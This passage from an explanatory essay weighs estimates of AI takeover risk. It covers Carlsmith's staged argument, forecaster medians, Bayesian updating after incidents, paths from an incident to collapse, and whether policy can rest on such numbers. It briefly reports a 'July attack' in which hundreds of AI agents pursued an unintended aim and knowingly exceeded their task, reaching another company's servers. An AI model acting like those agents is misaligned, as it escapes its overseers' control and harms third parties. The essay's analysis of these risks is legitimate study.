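| Eli Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |

The reviewers weren't a random sample, so their median means little. Their answers on the individual steps are more informative because they show where the reviewers disagree. Thorstad wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that people would lose power permanently. Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for the two steps about alignment and large failures, but his overall risk was a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expected powerful AI later, thought people could correct failures more easily, and gave only a 50% chance that losing power would be a catastrophe.

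A group of superforecasters also went through the six steps, and by May 2023 their median overall estimate was 1%. They thought dangerous systems were likely but mostly expected people to stop them. They gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did: 80%, 90% and 58%. But they put the chance of trillion-dollar failures at only 25%, and the chance of such failures growing into full disempowerment at 5%, compared with his 40%.

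Their six medians multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The gap could be the multiple-stage fallacy again, but it isn't proof of it, because the median of a group's overall answers doesn't have to equal the product of its medians for each stage.

### How much should one incident change?

Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of takeover, and an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't.

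Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, of which 50 are heading for takeover. If the incident happens in 40% of those and 20% of the other 950, it happens in 20 + 190 = 210 worlds. Of these 210, 20 are heading for takeover, so the estimate should rise from 5% to 20/210, or about 9.5%. The answer would be the same if the percentages were 80% and 40%, because only the ratio between them matters.

The next table shows the result for other ratios and starting points. The starting points of 0.1% and 25% are roughly where the typical skeptic and typical concerned participant began in the 2023 debate experiment.

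| How many times as likely if a takeover is coming | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05% | 2.6% | 14% |
| Equally likely | 0.1% | 5% | 25% |
| Twice | 0.2% | 9.5% | 40% |
| Ten times | 1% | 34% | 77% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what an incident means and still be far apart afterward.

The absence of an incident is also evidence. In the example, the incident doesn't happen in 790 worlds, and 30 of those (3.8%) are heading for takeover. So anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident should lower it somewhat if they watch for one and it doesn't happen.

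The ratio is hard to choose because nobody can observe the other worlds and count. A worried researcher could say about the July attack that hundreds of agents pursued an aim nobody had intended and knowingly exceeded their task, much as the argument for takeover would lead us to expect, which would put the ratio well above one. A skeptic could reply that any company that gives hundreds of capable agents impossible tasks and weak safeguards will eventually see something like this, even in a world where engineers then fix the problem. On that view, the ratio is close to one.

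It could even be below one if incidents frighten people into acting. Carlsmith expected a good number of these warning shots before any very large failure, which is one reason he gave large failures a probability of only 65%. Soares expects governments to waste them. He argues that if the world can't ban risky virus research, which has few defenders, it is unlikely to restrain a hugely profitable industry. Carlsmith answered that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could easily imagine an extreme worldwide backlash. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change attitudes, but thought few systems would be both capable enough to do that much damage and weak enough to stop.

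People who accept a ratio of two can still overstate the probability by applying it to too many incidents. Four independent incidents, each with a ratio of two, would raise a probability of 5% to 46%. But if all four came from the same training method at the same company, the later ones would add little evidence, because anyone who had seen the first would already expect more incidents like it.

The same dispute arises over AI's new abilities. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues that AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs don't show that it can sustain its own improvement without people. In effect, he would expect such proofs whether or not runaway self-improvement is possible. He is right that proving theorems is a different achievement, but Carlsmith's first step can happen without self-improvement. It requires systems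 that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, carry out plans and understand what power would let them do. The proofs are fairly direct evidence for the first property, but not for the other two.

### From an incident to a collapse, and from a collapse to extinction

Many incidents are evidence about only the early part of a path to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the rest of the path but gives no probabilities. In its main sequence, an AI-related failure has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and people can't preserve or recover what matters. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition needs its own argument, so evidence for one doesn't establish the whole sequence.

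The July attack got as far as real effects on another company's servers, but it didn't spread to power supplies or hospitals.

For an incident to cause a collapse, the damage would have to spread from one system to another. Communications need electricity, deliveries need communications, and hospitals need all three. Backup equipment, other suppliers and emergency procedures normally limit how far a failure spreads. The danger is greater when the failure also hinders repairs, for example if engineers can't coordinate because the phone network is down. A country could then have the people and equipment it needs but be unable to organize them.

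Even a collapse that lasts for generations needn't be permanent, because survivors may rebuild if they keep enough knowledge and can still cooperate. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore don't accept a failure to recover by some date as proof that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims a collapse would be irreversible has to explain what would permanently prevent people from rebuilding.

Some people depend much less than others on modern infrastructure and might survive its collapse, so an argument that AI would cause human extinction also has to explain what would kill them.

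People could also lose power permanently without any catastrophe, by handing over important decisions bit by bit until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add two terms:

Total risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

As an invented example, suppose a sudden catastrophe has a 10% chance, one in ten such catastrophes leads to permanent loss, and gradual loss has a 2% chance. The total risk is 1% + 2% = 3%. Someone who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it.

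### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of existential risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy, though they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, and they see no way to justify any particular estimate. Forecasters have no similar events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from, so they can rely only on personal judgment.

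Track records don't solve this problem, as a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor shows. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. A second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. With one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. With another, it would take about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still enormously exaggerate the probability of rare disasters.

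They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but they leave those aside, arguing that the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible rule for governments, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

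The main reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as if the risk is too low, or too hard to reduce, to justify doing more. Carlsmith similarly writes that people's actions often express bets about the future even if they make no forecasts. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also objected to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would increase it.

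Giving a range could be more honest than giving a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. You could guess from those three sides that the chance is one in three, but that number alone wouldn't show that you haven't seen the other three.

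Similarly, Lohn notes that a 25% estimate could come from someone with strong evidence on both sides or from someone with almost none. In his second case, the range runs from 0.1%, the degree to which the evidence supports a catastrophe, to 99.7%, the degree to which it leaves one plausible. A range that wide is useful for showing policymakers how little anyone knows, but they can't use it to decide what to do.

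A narrower range is sometimes enough to decide on a policy. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A safety law that costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.1%. Carlsmith's whole range, from 1% to 40%, is above this, so a government that accepted it wouldn't need a more precise estimate. A pause in AI development that costs $1 trillion and halves the chance would be worth it only if the chance is above 20%. Carlsmith's range doesn't settle that, because it includes chances both above and below 20%.

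Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about cheap measures, since they favor policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The two sides disagree most about expensive measures against extinction. If the loss is extinction rather than $10 trillion, even a tiny probability can seem to justify a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. The policy could then depend on whether the risk is 1% or one in a million, and a forecaster's track record can't show which is right.
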